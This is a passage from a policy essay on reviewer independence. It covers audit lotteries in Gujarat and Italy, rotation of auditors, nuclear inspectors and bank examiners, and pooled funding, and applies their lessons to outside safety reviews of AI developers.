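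More frequent inspections alone had less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a project report with nearly the same title, describes a parallel experiment that raised government inspections from about two to about four a year. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly in the preliminary analysis. The estimates are too imprecise to prove that better audits work better than extra inspections.

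### What did each part contribute?

The new system combined a lottery, a flat fee from a central pool, back-checks and, later, pay for accuracy. Every plant under it got all of these. Duflo and colleagues explain that they had too few plants to test each part separately, so any evidence on the parts comes from non-randomised comparisons.

Accuracy pay is the easiest to examine because it started later. In the first year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system fell from season to season, as expected if plants were cleaning up. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system. That is good evidence that the bonus had an effect, but two other things changed at the same time. To explain the pay formula, the researchers applied it to each auditor's first-year readings, so auditors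 learned how inaccurate they had been just as they began to be paid for accuracy. The number of audit firms working under the new system also rose from 18 to 27. The bonus can't explain the whole effect of the new system, because auditors working under it had reported more pollution from the start.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant the researchers had assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the difference. Neither can extra income or the awareness of being studied, which should have affected all of a firm's work. The gap between a firm's readings and the back-checks was also 0.15 standard deviations smaller at assigned plants, but that difference could be due to chance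 (p = 0.12). Firms may also have sent their more careful teams to the plants where they expected a back-check.

In Gujarat, much of the leniency came from the terms of the job, and the same firms became stricter when the terms changed. This matters for a field with few reviewers, because the calculation about picking the most lenient candidate treats leniency as a fixed trait.

Back-checks may also work without assignment, though Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. In the last season, audit firms that had recently had a back-check reported more accurately at plants under the old system, where the plant still chose and paid them. They may have realised that someone could check their work there too.

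The experiment changed all the main terms of the silence condition at once, so nobody can tell from the results what a lottery, a pooled fee or back-checks would do alone. The researchers argue that each would be weak without the others. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with occasional checks. If nobody checked the audits, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling has a reason not to sample.

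### What the state adopted

The regulator's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but any change also needed the agreement of the High Court, which had created the audit system. The new rules took effect in January 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random and that plants pay a fixed price. *Gazette Notifications* (2020), a list of official notices from the compliance company Simpliance, shows that the regulator was still assigning auditors by lottery for 2020–21.

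J-PAL says the board has integrated the tested reforms but omits an important exception. 3ie found that, as of 2019, officials were still reading through the audit reports themselves instead of paying outside experts to repeat measurements at the plants. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggests that money, staff and the influence of existing auditors may have played a part.

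The board had therefore adopted a combination that the experiment never tested, and without back-checks it lacked the best way to find out whether the combination worked. A lottery may be cheaper and less threatening to auditors than a second measurement, but the experiment can't show that the lottery is the most important part of the package. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the whole package cost only about $1,300 per plant and, under strong assumptions, brought benefits of about $7,300.

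Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the scheme but by 2019 had changed nothing, partly because they had no existing system of outside audits to reform. India's environment ministry issued national rules in August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that a designated agency will certify auditors and monitor their performance, and that auditors will be assigned at random. The *Corporate Affairs Bulletin* (2025) notes that the rules leave the details of the random assignment and the fees to later guidelines. The legal commentary *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

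### Italy's lottery for municipal auditors

Italy adopted a lottery for all municipal auditors, whose work is closer to expert review because they give advice as well as check figures. Every municipality needs professional auditors to review its budget during a three-year term. Mayors could choose them until August 2011, when the national government replaced the mayors' choice with a random draw during a debt crisis.

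Vannutelli (*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, 2022) used the timing of the change to measure its effects. Each municipality switched when its current auditor's term ended, and for historical reasons that mayors couldn't control, these terms ended at different times between 2012 and 2015. She compared municipalities that had just received a randomly drawn auditor with others still waiting for one, before and after the switch. If the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, the difference in how they changed is the effect of the reform.

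The lottery broke many close ties between auditors and the municipalities they audited. The share of auditors who lived in the municipality fell from 31 percent before the reform to less than 1 percent afterwards. The share reappointed for a second term fell from 57 to 1 percent. The share with the same surname as a local politician, a rough sign of family ties, fell from 7 to 1 percent.

Budgets improved as soon as the new auditors arrived, and stayed better throughout their terms. Debt repayments rose by 9 percent and net surpluses by 8 percent. Municipalities achieved this without cutting spending. Local property tax revenue rose by more than 20 percent, mostly because they taxed more property rather than raising rates. The effect was larger where more buildings had been missing from the tax records. Vannutelli argues that stricter oversight forced mayors to pursue tax evaders they had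 previously tolerated for political reasons.

Several comparisons suggest that auditors had been too close to mayors. The reform had more effect where the risk of capture had been higher, for example where the previous auditor lived locally or where there had been corruption investigations. It also had more effect where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. Finally, it had more effect when the outgoing auditor had been in a first term, and so could still hope for reappointment, than when the auditor had been in a second, which fits the silence condition.

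The makeup of the pool also mattered. Almost 14,000 new auditors joined the list and made up around 60 percent of it. In small municipalities, most of the improvement came from places that drew a newcomer. Larger municipalities could draw only auditors with municipal experience, and they improved too, so newcomers can't explain all of the improvement.

The newcomers knew little about municipal budgets, but they had as much general accounting experience as the others. According to a later summary of Vannutelli's results, the effects were larger when auditors had more expertise, and there may be a trade-off between bias and information. An outsider may be less biased but still needs to understand the accounts.

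This study can't show that the auditors' reports became more accurate, because nobody repeated the audits. It measures municipalities' actions against the national government's aims. A government worried about debt would welcome a larger surplus, but residents might have preferred lower taxes. The reform also ended almost all reappointments, so the study can't separate the effect of the lottery from the effect of auditors losing repeat work.

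The lottery was also hard to defend politically. In December 2019, large municipalities persuaded the national government to let them choose the head of the audit committee again.

### South Korea's designated auditors

South Korea's financial regulator has long assigned auditors to companies with warning signs such as accounting violations or weak finances. In 2020 it began assigning them to healthy companies too. A listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six years must generally accept an assigned one for the next three. Few other fields have tried anything similar, and a US proposal to have a board assign credit-rating agencies never took effect.

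Kim and Yi (2009) studied the older system in *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* and found that companies with designated auditors had lower discretionary accruals, the accounting adjustments that managers can use to make profits look better. That suggests stricter auditing, but the regulator had picked these companies because something seemed wrong, and any auditor might take extra care with a troubled client. Lower accruals are also only an indirect sign of honest accounts. For both reasons, this evidence is much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

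Korean companies have complained that designated auditors charge more and may not know their industry. The complaint about fees is predictable, because a company that has to use a particular firm can't ask another for a lower price. The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem by fixing the price in advance. The complaint about industry knowledge is harder to dismiss. It sometimes comes from companies that would prefer a more lenient auditor, but it is consistent with Vannutelli's finding that expertise makes assigned auditors more effective.

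### Peer reviewers whom authors suggest

Peer review at scientific journals is the closest comparison to a critique of research plans. Many journals let authors suggest reviewers, and editors often send a paper to one suggested reviewer and one they chose themselves. Researchers can then compare two reviews of the same paper, so any difference between them can't be due to one kind of reviewer getting weaker papers.

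Wager, Parkin and Tamber (2006) compared the two kinds of reviewer on 100 papers in *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?*. People who didn't know who had suggested each reviewer scored the reviews for quality. Schroter, Tite and colleagues made a similar comparison across ten biomedical journals in *Differences in Review Quality and Recommendations for Publication Between Peer Reviewers Suggested by Authors or by Editors* (2006). Both studies found no real difference in quality, but reviewers suggested by authors were more likely to recommend publication. In the Wager study, the two groups' recommendations were similar by the time authors had responded to the comments.

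Letting the party under review choose its reviewer appears to soften the verdict without weakening the criticism. If this held for AI, a developer could learn as much from a reviewer it picked as from an assigned one, but outsiders should be more wary of the chosen reviewer's overall conclusion.

But a thorough, polite review can get a high quality score and still overlook a flaw that invalidates the paper, because the scores are based on features such as whether the review discusses the paper's methods and gives reasons for its comments. Authors may also suggest reviewers who understand the work better and are right to like it. Neither study had a known correct verdict, so a more favourable recommendation isn't necessarily biased.

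Journal authors also have considerably less control over review than an AI developer that picks its only reviewer, as developers usually do. Authors only suggest names, and the editor decides whether to use them, chooses another reviewer, and makes the final decision. The journal studies may therefore understate the effect.

### Applying this to AI safety reviews

A second team could check the factual parts of a safety review as Gujarat's back-checkers did, by rerunning a random fifth of the tests for dangerous capabilities. To make this fair, the developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model and the test settings, and give the second team the same access as the first. Otherwise a change to the model between the two tests could make an honest reviewer look careless.

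For these parts, the Gujarat results suggest that a developer's usual reviewers might report more accurately if they were assigned by lottery, paid a fixed fee and had their work back-checked, even if no new reviewers enter the field. These reviewers probably invent results less often than Gujarat's auditors did, so there may be less to gain.

A back-check can't show whether a judgement about a research plan is right, and a bonus for agreeing with a second reviewer would mainly reward guessing what colleagues would say. That would discourage unusual objections, which are often the reason for asking an outsider. It would be better to base accuracy pay on whether reviewers find planted flaws, though someone would have to keep making convincing new ones.

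For such judgements, Italy is the more useful precedent. Its auditors worked without routine back-checks and advised on matters with no single correct answer, yet assigning them at random still changed what mayors did. But a national court of auditors oversaw them, and mayors had to accept whoever they were assigned.

A lottery also needs enough qualified people. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year, and more firms volunteered for the new system than it needed. Italy's figures imply a list of roughly 23,000 auditors. In a small field, even a modest right to object can undo much of the lottery's benefit. Suppose a developer can rank five reviewers perfectly by leniency and reject any two. It rejects the two strictest, and a reviewer drawn at random from the other three is, on average, 0.55 standard deviations more lenient than the pool. If the developer could choose freely,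 that figure would be 1.16, so two objections restore almost half the advantage of free choice. With 20 reviewers, two objections give an advantage of only 0.18. An AI lottery should therefore probably require documented grounds for any objection, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, at least until the pool grows.

Learning how a developer trains and tests its models takes time, and drawing a new reviewer every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a client's books first. Italy's three-year term is a reasonable template.

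Finally, both lotteries relied on the force of law. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to file an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. About 30 percent of the plants in the experiment filed no audit in a given year, under both the old and new systems. Some had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them, but others risked the penalties.

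## Studies of rotation and term limits

A rotation rule restricts a company less than a lottery does, because the company can still choose its reviewer but has to replace it on schedule. Many countries impose such rules on financial auditors, and regulators of nuclear plants and banks have had to decide how long an inspector should stay at one site.

### People, firms and cooling-off periods

In a financial audit, the partner is the senior accountant who leads the work and signs the report. Partner rotation replaces that person with a colleague, while the firm keeps the client, the fee and the files. Firm rotation means the client switches to a different audit firm. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires lead partners to step down after five years but lets the firm stay indefinitely.

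"Cooling-off period" can also mean either the time a partner or firm must stay away before returning to a former client, or the time a reviewer must wait before taking a job at a former client. Sarbanes-Oxley imposes the second kind by barring a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year.

A term limit is weak unless reviewers must also wait before returning to the role or joining the developer's staff. Without both waiting periods, reviewers in their last year could still lose a chance at reappointment or a job by criticizing the developer.

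### Long relationships and audit quality

The early studies compared auditors who had served their clients for different lengths of time. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in the first three years of an audit firm's tenure, and no more common in very long relationships. Carey and Simnett (2006) found that long-serving individual partners in Australia were less likely to give a distressed company a going-concern warning. A firm may get better at auditing a client over time while the partner in charge gets more lenient.

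In most of these cases, though, the company decided when to change auditors. A company in trouble may seek a new one, which would make new auditors look worse than they are. Mandatory rotation gives better evidence because the auditor changes on a fixed schedule.

### Partner rotation in China

China has required audit partners to rotate since 2003. Lennox, Wu and Zhang's *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* used unusual data on audit adjustments, which are corrections to a company's draft accounts before publication. Adjustments result from the auditor's own work, so they measure audit quality more directly than the discretionary accruals in the Korean study.

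According to ACCA (2018), an international accountancy body, auditors made adjustments in 77 percent of partners' final years and 75 percent of their successors' first years, compared with 66 percent of years that rotation didn't affect. Nearly twice as many adjustments lowered profits as raised them. The average reduction was 16.2 percent and the average increase about 9.8 percent.

The incoming partner's fresh perspective could explain the first-year rise but not the final-year rise. Lennox and colleagues suggest a kind of peer review, where the departing partner takes more care because a successor will soon review the same accounts. Departing partners also had less to lose by annoying the client. The study can't separate these two explanations, but a rule requiring the successor to read the old files would take advantage of both.

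The improvement is also limited to the years around the change. With a five-year term, the adjustment rate is about 10 percentage points higher in two of the five years, which averages 4 points over the term.

Audit partners in China can return to a client after two years away. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that companies with larger adjustments just before the two years ended were more likely to get their old partner back, and that returning partners tended to treat those companies more favourably. Another weakness, according to CUHK Business School, is that outgoing and incoming auditors often have close ties. Results elsewhere are also mixed. Chi, Huang and colleagues (2009) found no consistent evidence that a five-year limit in Taiwan had improved audits.

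### Firm rotation in Italy, Europe and the United States

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms for decades. A company appointed a firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice, for a maximum of nine years. In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) predicted that audit firms would be more lenient in the first two terms, when they could still hope for renewal, than in the third. They judged audit quality by how conservative the accounts were. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*, by Zanella for Bocconi University, reports that the prediction held.

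That fits the silence condition, but a firm in its third term has also had at least six years to learn the client's business. A second Italian study, *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015), lends more support to the learning explanation. It found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of firm than later on. New firms discounted their fees at first, then more than recovered the discount by charging extra later. The study concludes that the Italian evidence doesn't support mandatory rotation.

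If both studies are right, firm rotation leads to a strict final term for the outgoing firm, followed by a weak first term for its replacement. Organisations that review AI models could follow the same pattern.

In August 2011, the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, asked for comments on whether to require firm rotation by limiting how many consecutive years a firm could audit the same company (PCAOB, 2011). *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation* (Doty, 2011), a speech by the board's chairman, described a "fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor" and presented rotation as a counterweight. The board couldn't easily change who paid, but it could try to use rotation to make each client less valuable to keep.

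Even then, support was lukewarm. Another board member urged caution in a statement, *Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation* (Hanson, 2011). *PCAOB Standing Advisory Group Views Auditor Independence as Core to Auditing* (Hamilton, 2011) describes a mixed reaction from the board's advisory group that November. Companies and audit firms objected to the cost and to the loss of auditors' knowledge about their clients. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the board from requiring rotation. The bill never became law, but by early 2014 the board had stopped working on the idea.

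That same year, the European Union adopted the opposite approach, generally requiring listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years. Member states can allow 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if two firms share it. A firm that leaves cannot audit the company again for four years. Individual audit partners must rotate too, and Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical evidence*, explains the worry that having both rules brings in new auditors more often but gives them less reason to get to know a client they will soon lose.

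Reviews of the research have mostly supported the American position. Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio (2015), in *The audit mandatory rotation rule*, concluded that the benefits of firm rotation had not yet been shown to outweigh its costs. Cameran and Pettinicchio (2026), in *Auditor rotation*, concluded that firm rotation has limited or negative effects on quality and that partner rotation is a more balanced solution. The same small group of researchers wrote both reviews and several of the Italian studies, so these aren't independent opinions.

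### Factory inspectors who come back

Big brands often send outside inspectors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied what affects the number of violations these inspectors record. A later summary, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), describes a sample of nearly 17,000 inspections at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Inspectors recorded fewer violations when:

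- the team had been to that supplier before
- the team had less experience or training
- everyone on the team was a man
- the supplier paid for the inspection instead of the buyer

Nobody repeated the inspections, so a lower count of problems could mean that a factory was in better condition. Suppliers may have fixed problems between visits, for example, and those that pay for their own inspections may differ from those that don't. Better conditions are a less plausible explanation for the lower counts from inspectors with less training.

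The first two results help separate the effects of knowledge and familiarity, which grow together in the auditing studies. Inspectors with more general experience reported more problems, while those who had previous contact with the same site reported fewer. If both effects are real, the best choice is an experienced inspector who is new to the factory, and a rotation rule should move experienced people between sites instead of replacing them with beginners. How well this works depends on how much of the job is specific to the site. A factory inspector can look for blocked fire exits almost anywhere, but a nuclear plant is harder to learn.

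### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978. Before that, its inspectors worked from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, much of it reading records. Resident inspectors work full time at one plant and usually live nearby, so they are among the closest precedents for embedded reviewers at AI companies.

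The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has several times changed its policy on how long resident inspectors should stay at one site. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) covers the first two decades, and *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records the latest decision.

| Date | Limit at one plant | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
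| Before 1981 | 3 years | Protecting objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | No sign of lost objectivity, and trouble keeping staff |
| 1984 | None | Fear of losing experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look |
| From 1998 | 7 years, at first as a pilot | Saving relocation costs |
| 2025 | 10 years | Trouble filling posts |

The limit was removed in 1984, after a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation* reported that learning a plant takes between six months and two years, and most of the resident inspectors GAO interviewed said one to two years. Plants differ in design, and so do the companies that run them. Some inspectors said that after a couple of years they saw patterns in faults they had earlier noted as isolated, and that these patterns led them to deeper problems.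 An inspector who needs one to two years to learn the plant is less than fully effective for 20 to 40 percent of a five-year tour.

The NRC also lost inspectors to forced moves. When it began sending regional inspectors to live near plants, 17 percent of its reactor operations inspectors left in a year, up from 3.5 percent the year before. By late 1997, according to Callan, the average resident had been at the current plant for 1.4 years and the average senior resident for 2.1. Many were therefore still learning. The five-year limit can't have been the main cause of these short stays, because inspectors were leaving long before they reached it. In that fiscal year, 39 of about 175 left the programme.

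There is little evidence on whether term limits protect objectivity. Callan credits the five-year limit with helping to maintain it but offers no measurements. GAO found no significant problem but acknowledged that the NRC had only limited ways to test for one. NRC's *Benchmarking*, a comparison with other agencies, reports that the Department of Energy has no limit for similar staff and that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board dropped its guideline in 2022. None of the agencies was worried about objectivity, but several were struggling to fill posts, which gave them a practical reason not to see familiarity as a problem.

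The NRC also uses milder measures. Its current inspection manual, NRC (2026), requires residents to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, and normally allows about three months for the old resident to hand over to the new one. One resident had told GAO that seeing other plants gives inspectors a standard for judging whether a plant is clean enough. The agency also discourages residents from socialising with plant staff (NRC, 2022).

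### Examiners inside banks

Bank examiners are another precedent, and Anthropic has compared its embedded reviewers to them. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest US banks, and some of its supervisory staff had offices inside them. After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a former investment banker who taught at Columbia, to work with eight of its senior officials on what had gone wrong.

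Beim (2014), in *Testimony of David O. Beim*, told a Senate subcommittee that the 2009 report had found supervisors too deferential to the banks, which made them less aggressive in looking for problems and following up on them. He calls this a weak form of capture, in which the regulator has rules but doesn't strictly enforce them. The report found no evidence that the New York Fed had put banks' interests ahead of the public's.

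Beim says examiners deferred to the banks partly because they depended on them for understanding. Around 1980, when he worked at Bankers Trust, the New York Fed asked his team to explain swaps, then a new kind of financial contract. After several hours, the officials still knew far less than the bankers. He argues that a regulator can demand data, but bankers will explain what the data mean only if the relationship is friendly. Embedded reviewers at an AI company may depend on its engineers in the same way, and newcomers will depend on them most.

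The examiners' deference seems to have had causes besides familiarity. CU Times (2014) quotes a passage in which some interviewees blamed it on a lack of seniority and training. Examiners also found it demoralising when banks complained about them and their own managers gave them too little support. Rotation would do little about that, because a new examiner would have the same managers. In 2016 the Fed's inspector general still found that supervision staff kept their views to themselves, for reasons including fear of retaliation and a belief that speaking up would achieve nothing (Federal Reserve OIG, 2016). A serious finding can therefore be dropped inside the reviewing organisation before the reviewed party has a chance to soften it.

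The 2009 report relies on interviews held after the financial crisis, when people were looking for explanations, and it didn't compare examiners based in banks with those who only visited. But it may be unusually frank. Common Dreams (2014) reports that Beim's team wrote candidly because the report was supposed to stay internal. It became public only because a commission investigating the crisis subpoenaed it.

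Beim gives more weight to examiners' hopes of a better-paid job at a bank. US law already makes some senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined. He thinks the most important remedy is a three-year ban on jobs anywhere in the regulated industry. He mentions that the official who led supervision of Goldman Sachs later joined GE Capital, a move that a ban limited to Goldman wouldn't have prevented. But he can't show that the prospect of such a job influenced the official's decisions.

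Some evidence counts against his view. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of US bank regulators and found that more of them moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, one would expect the opposite. Strict enforcement may make people who know the rules more valuable to banks. The prospect of a bank job might then encourage examiners to learn the rules thoroughly, and a long ban on taking such jobs would remove that incentive as well as the conflict of interest.

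A new examiner hired from industry may not be more independent than an old one. Federal Reserve (2009), a review of the New York Fed's operations, describes a supervision group growing by 18 percent, with many new staff coming from industry. It warns that these hires can take time to develop a supervisor's perspective. A reviewer who has just left an AI company could have the same difficulty.

### Rotation when few people can do the work

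For AI companies, the evidence favours rotating individual reviewers over rotating the organisations they work for. A new lead reviewer from the same organisation can read the old files, question the old conclusions and work alongside the outgoing reviewer for a few weeks. If a reviewer needs four months to learn a developer's systems, learning takes up a third of a one-year term but a ninth of a three-year term. That supports a term of about three years, as Italy gives its municipal auditors. However, the four-month figure is a guess, and the systems may change so quickly that every reviewer has to keep relearning them.

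Rotating individual reviewers doesn't remove their organisation's incentive to keep its access. An audit firm that rotates partners still wants to keep the client, and a nonprofit that rotates lead reviewers still wants access to next year's model. Rotating organisations would help, but only if enough of them are competent. If only two are, and they alternate every three years, each knows in its final year that it could return after three years away. With the same invented figures as before ($200,000 a year, a discount factor of 0.9 and q at 0.3), the expected cost of candour in that year is about $228,000 instead of zero, unless the rules oblige the developer to take the organisation back.

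Brief visits to other developers could give an embedded reviewer perspective, as a week at another plant does for a resident inspector. Such visits would be riskier for AI companies than for nuclear utilities, because AI companies compete closely and the visitor would know a rival's secrets. It would be safer for reviewers at different companies to compare their standards, such as how much testing they expect before accepting a claim, without discussing what they have seen.

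A one-year cooling-off ban on working for the developer under review seems a reasonable start. It should also cover consulting and grants, since either could serve the same purpose as a job. A three-year, industry-wide ban would deter many qualified people from reviewing, and the NRC's experience suggests that empty posts can quickly become the bigger problem.

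## Histories of pooled funding

Under a rotation rule, the developer still pays each new reviewer directly. With pooled funding, developers pay into a shared fund, which then pays the reviewer. Industries have paid for research and oversight through shared funds since at least the 1950s. Some of those funds supported work that went against their contributors' interests, but a fund run by the tobacco industry helped its contributors mislead the public for decades.

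### Four choices in designing a pool

A pool protects reviewers only if its contributors can't put the same pressure on the people who run it. Suppose five developers each give $10 million a year and any of them may leave. A developer that dislikes its last review can cut the budget by 20 percent by leaving. The fund's managers will know this when they decide whom to assign next, so the silence condition applies to them too. The problem is worse when contributions are unequal. If one developer gives $50 million and the other four give $10 million each, the largest contributor can remove more than half the budget. A binding promise to pay for five years would weaken the threat, and a legal duty to pay would nearly remove it.

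A legal duty would also determine which companies take part. A voluntary pool is likely to attract companies that expect good reviews, while those with more to hide keep their money and avoid scrutiny.

Contributors who control the board can steer a pool without threatening to leave or interfering in any single review, because the board decides which questions to fund. A board of developers could pay for excellent research on minor risks and none on major ones.

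If the pool pays reviewers but each developer chooses its own, the reviewer still depends on that developer for its next job, and q hardly changes. For this reason, the Gujarat scheme combined its central pool with a lottery to assign auditors.

### Escrow protects only the current fee

Escrow needs no board and no other contributors, but the condition for releasing the money matters. If the developer has to confirm that the work is satisfactory, it can hold up the fee over a harsh report, which defeats the purpose of the escrow. It would be safer to give the third party holding the money a checklist it can apply without judging the conclusions, such as whether the report covers each agreed question and cites its evidence. The account should also hold a reserve for extra work, because a reviewer who finds something alarming halfway through will need more time, and the developer may not want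 to pay for it.

The current fee is usually a small part of what a reviewer could lose. Suppose the fee is $200,000 and a harsh report adds a 10 percent chance that the developer won't pay, for an expected loss of $20,000. With the same invented figures as before, the threat to future work adds $540,000. Escrow removes only the $20,000.

A developer could deposit three years' fees up front and give up the right to cancel. The expected cost of candour in the first year would fall only to about $437,000, because the reviewer would still hope for a fourth year. If the contract also ruled out a fourth year, candour would cost the reviewer nothing from the first report onwards, except any chance of a job. Escrow and a term limit therefore work much better together than separately. But a reviewer whose income is completely secure has less financial reason to work hard, so each year's fee might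 also be released only if the reviewer's work passes a back-check.

### Who pays for credit ratings

The best evidence on the effects of changing who pays comes from credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a bond's issuer is to repay it. The agencies once earned their income by selling ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

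*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about 20 percent of a rating category, which saved issuers roughly 0.1 percentage points in interest. Since Moody's rated the same bonds, a general change in the bond market can't explain the rise. S&P raised its ratings only where issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, which suggests that the fees caused the rise.

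Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. An issuer may share more private information with an agency it has hired, and some evidence from the same period supports this. Agencies that charged issuers improved at predicting defaults relative to those that charged investors. Safety reviews depend even more on what the developer is willing to show, so a pool that cuts the commercial tie between developer and reviewer should come with guaranteed access for the reviewer.

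Competition from an agency with a different payer can also improve a rating agency's work. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, found that S&P's ratings of companies became more responsive to changes in credit risk after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began covering those companies too. Xia's explanation is that S&P worried more about its reputation once investors could compare its ratings with another agency's. Egan-Jones presumably didn't pick companies at random, so other changes at those companies may account for some of the improvement. But in China, nine established agencies also inflated their ratings less after a new agency paid by investors entered the market in 2010. Earlier research had found that ratings got worse when the newcomer also charged issuers.

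For AI, this suggests that a pool could help even if developers kept hiring their own reviewers. It could pay for an occasional second review of the same system, and the hired reviewers would know that readers might compare the two reviews.

A rating agency's strictness depends on more than who pays it. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that issuers pay, and found that neither arrangement produced consistently stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. These agencies had already competed for years, so the comparison can't show how S&P would behave if investors still paid it.

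Investors have their own interests too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards the position of the investor who was their client, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Free-riding is another problem. In a model by Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, ratings paid for by investors are more accurate but don't take over the market, partly because some investors benefit from ratings that others have bought. Free-riding would be extreme with published safety reviews, since nobody needs to buy a report that anyone can read. Selling reviews to readers is therefore hard to combine with a publication right, and a pool or levy is a more natural way to pay for them.

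### The rating board that Congress left optional

Inflated ratings of mortgage-backed securities contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. In 2010, Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed that a new board choose which agency gave such a security its initial rating. The US Senate passed their amendment as part of the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act.

*Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011), from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how the board would have worked. Investor representatives would hold a majority, alongside at least one member from the issuers, at least one from the rating agencies and one independent member. The board could use a lottery or a rotating list to choose an agency, but couldn't consider which one the issuer preferred. It would assess each agency's accuracy at least once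 a year and could give better performers more work. An agency could refuse an assignment if it explained why in writing.

The proposal didn't pool any money. Issuers would still pay the agency that rated them, but they could no longer reward it with the next assignment. They could buy extra ratings after receiving the assigned one, which would have brought back some of the ratings shopping that Skreta and Veldkamp modelled.

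The final law weakened the amendment. It required the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". If the SEC acted, it had to use the Franken board unless it found something better. SEC staff finished the study in December 2012. The SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) states on its cover that the Commission had expressed no view on the findings. According to the law firm Orrick, the report compared an assignment system with two alternatives and recommended a roundtable.

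At the roundtable in May 2013, the three largest agencies opposed the board. Carrier Management (2013) reports that S&P's president warned of new conflicts of interest, high costs and a slow start that would unsettle the market. Scott Garrett, a Republican congressman, argued that assigning an agency amounts to a "tacit endorsement" of its rating, and that investors already relied too much on ratings. The Star Tribune's *Franken's plan for ratings reform finds no SEC consensus* (2013) describes the industry's preferred alternative, in which issuers still choose an agency but others can publish ratings nobody has asked for. The SEC had already tried to encourage this through its rules, but Better Markets' *Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M* (2022), a letter from a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, calls the relevant rule wholly ineffective.

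The SEC seems never to have formally rejected the board. The House Financial Services Committee's *Bond Rating Agencies* (2021), a staff memo, notes that the SEC had taken no action on payment by issuers since 2013, even though an advisory committee recommended reforms in 2020. The most likely explanation is that the law let the SEC do nothing and large companies had strong reasons to oppose any action. The three biggest agencies still earned 91 percent of the industry's revenue in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

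Garrett's objection also applies to AI. If a public body assigns the reviewer, people may take a favourable review as official approval of the model. The reviewer can state what it didn't examine, but many readers will see only the verdict.

### Two research pools

The Health Effects Institute is a US nonprofit, founded in 1980, that studies how air pollution affects health. It gets roughly equal funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's vehicle makers. A board of directors governs it, one expert committee oversees the research, and a separate committee reviews the results.

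In the 1990s, the Health Effects Institute handled a dispute that resembles a confidential safety review. Harvard researchers had followed adults in six US cities and found higher death rates where the air was dirtier. The EPA used this "Six Cities" study and a larger one based on American Cancer Society data to justify stricter limits on fine particles. Critics demanded the underlying data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Down To Earth's *Drive against diesel* explains that Harvard and the American Cancer Society instead asked the institute to organise an independent analysis.

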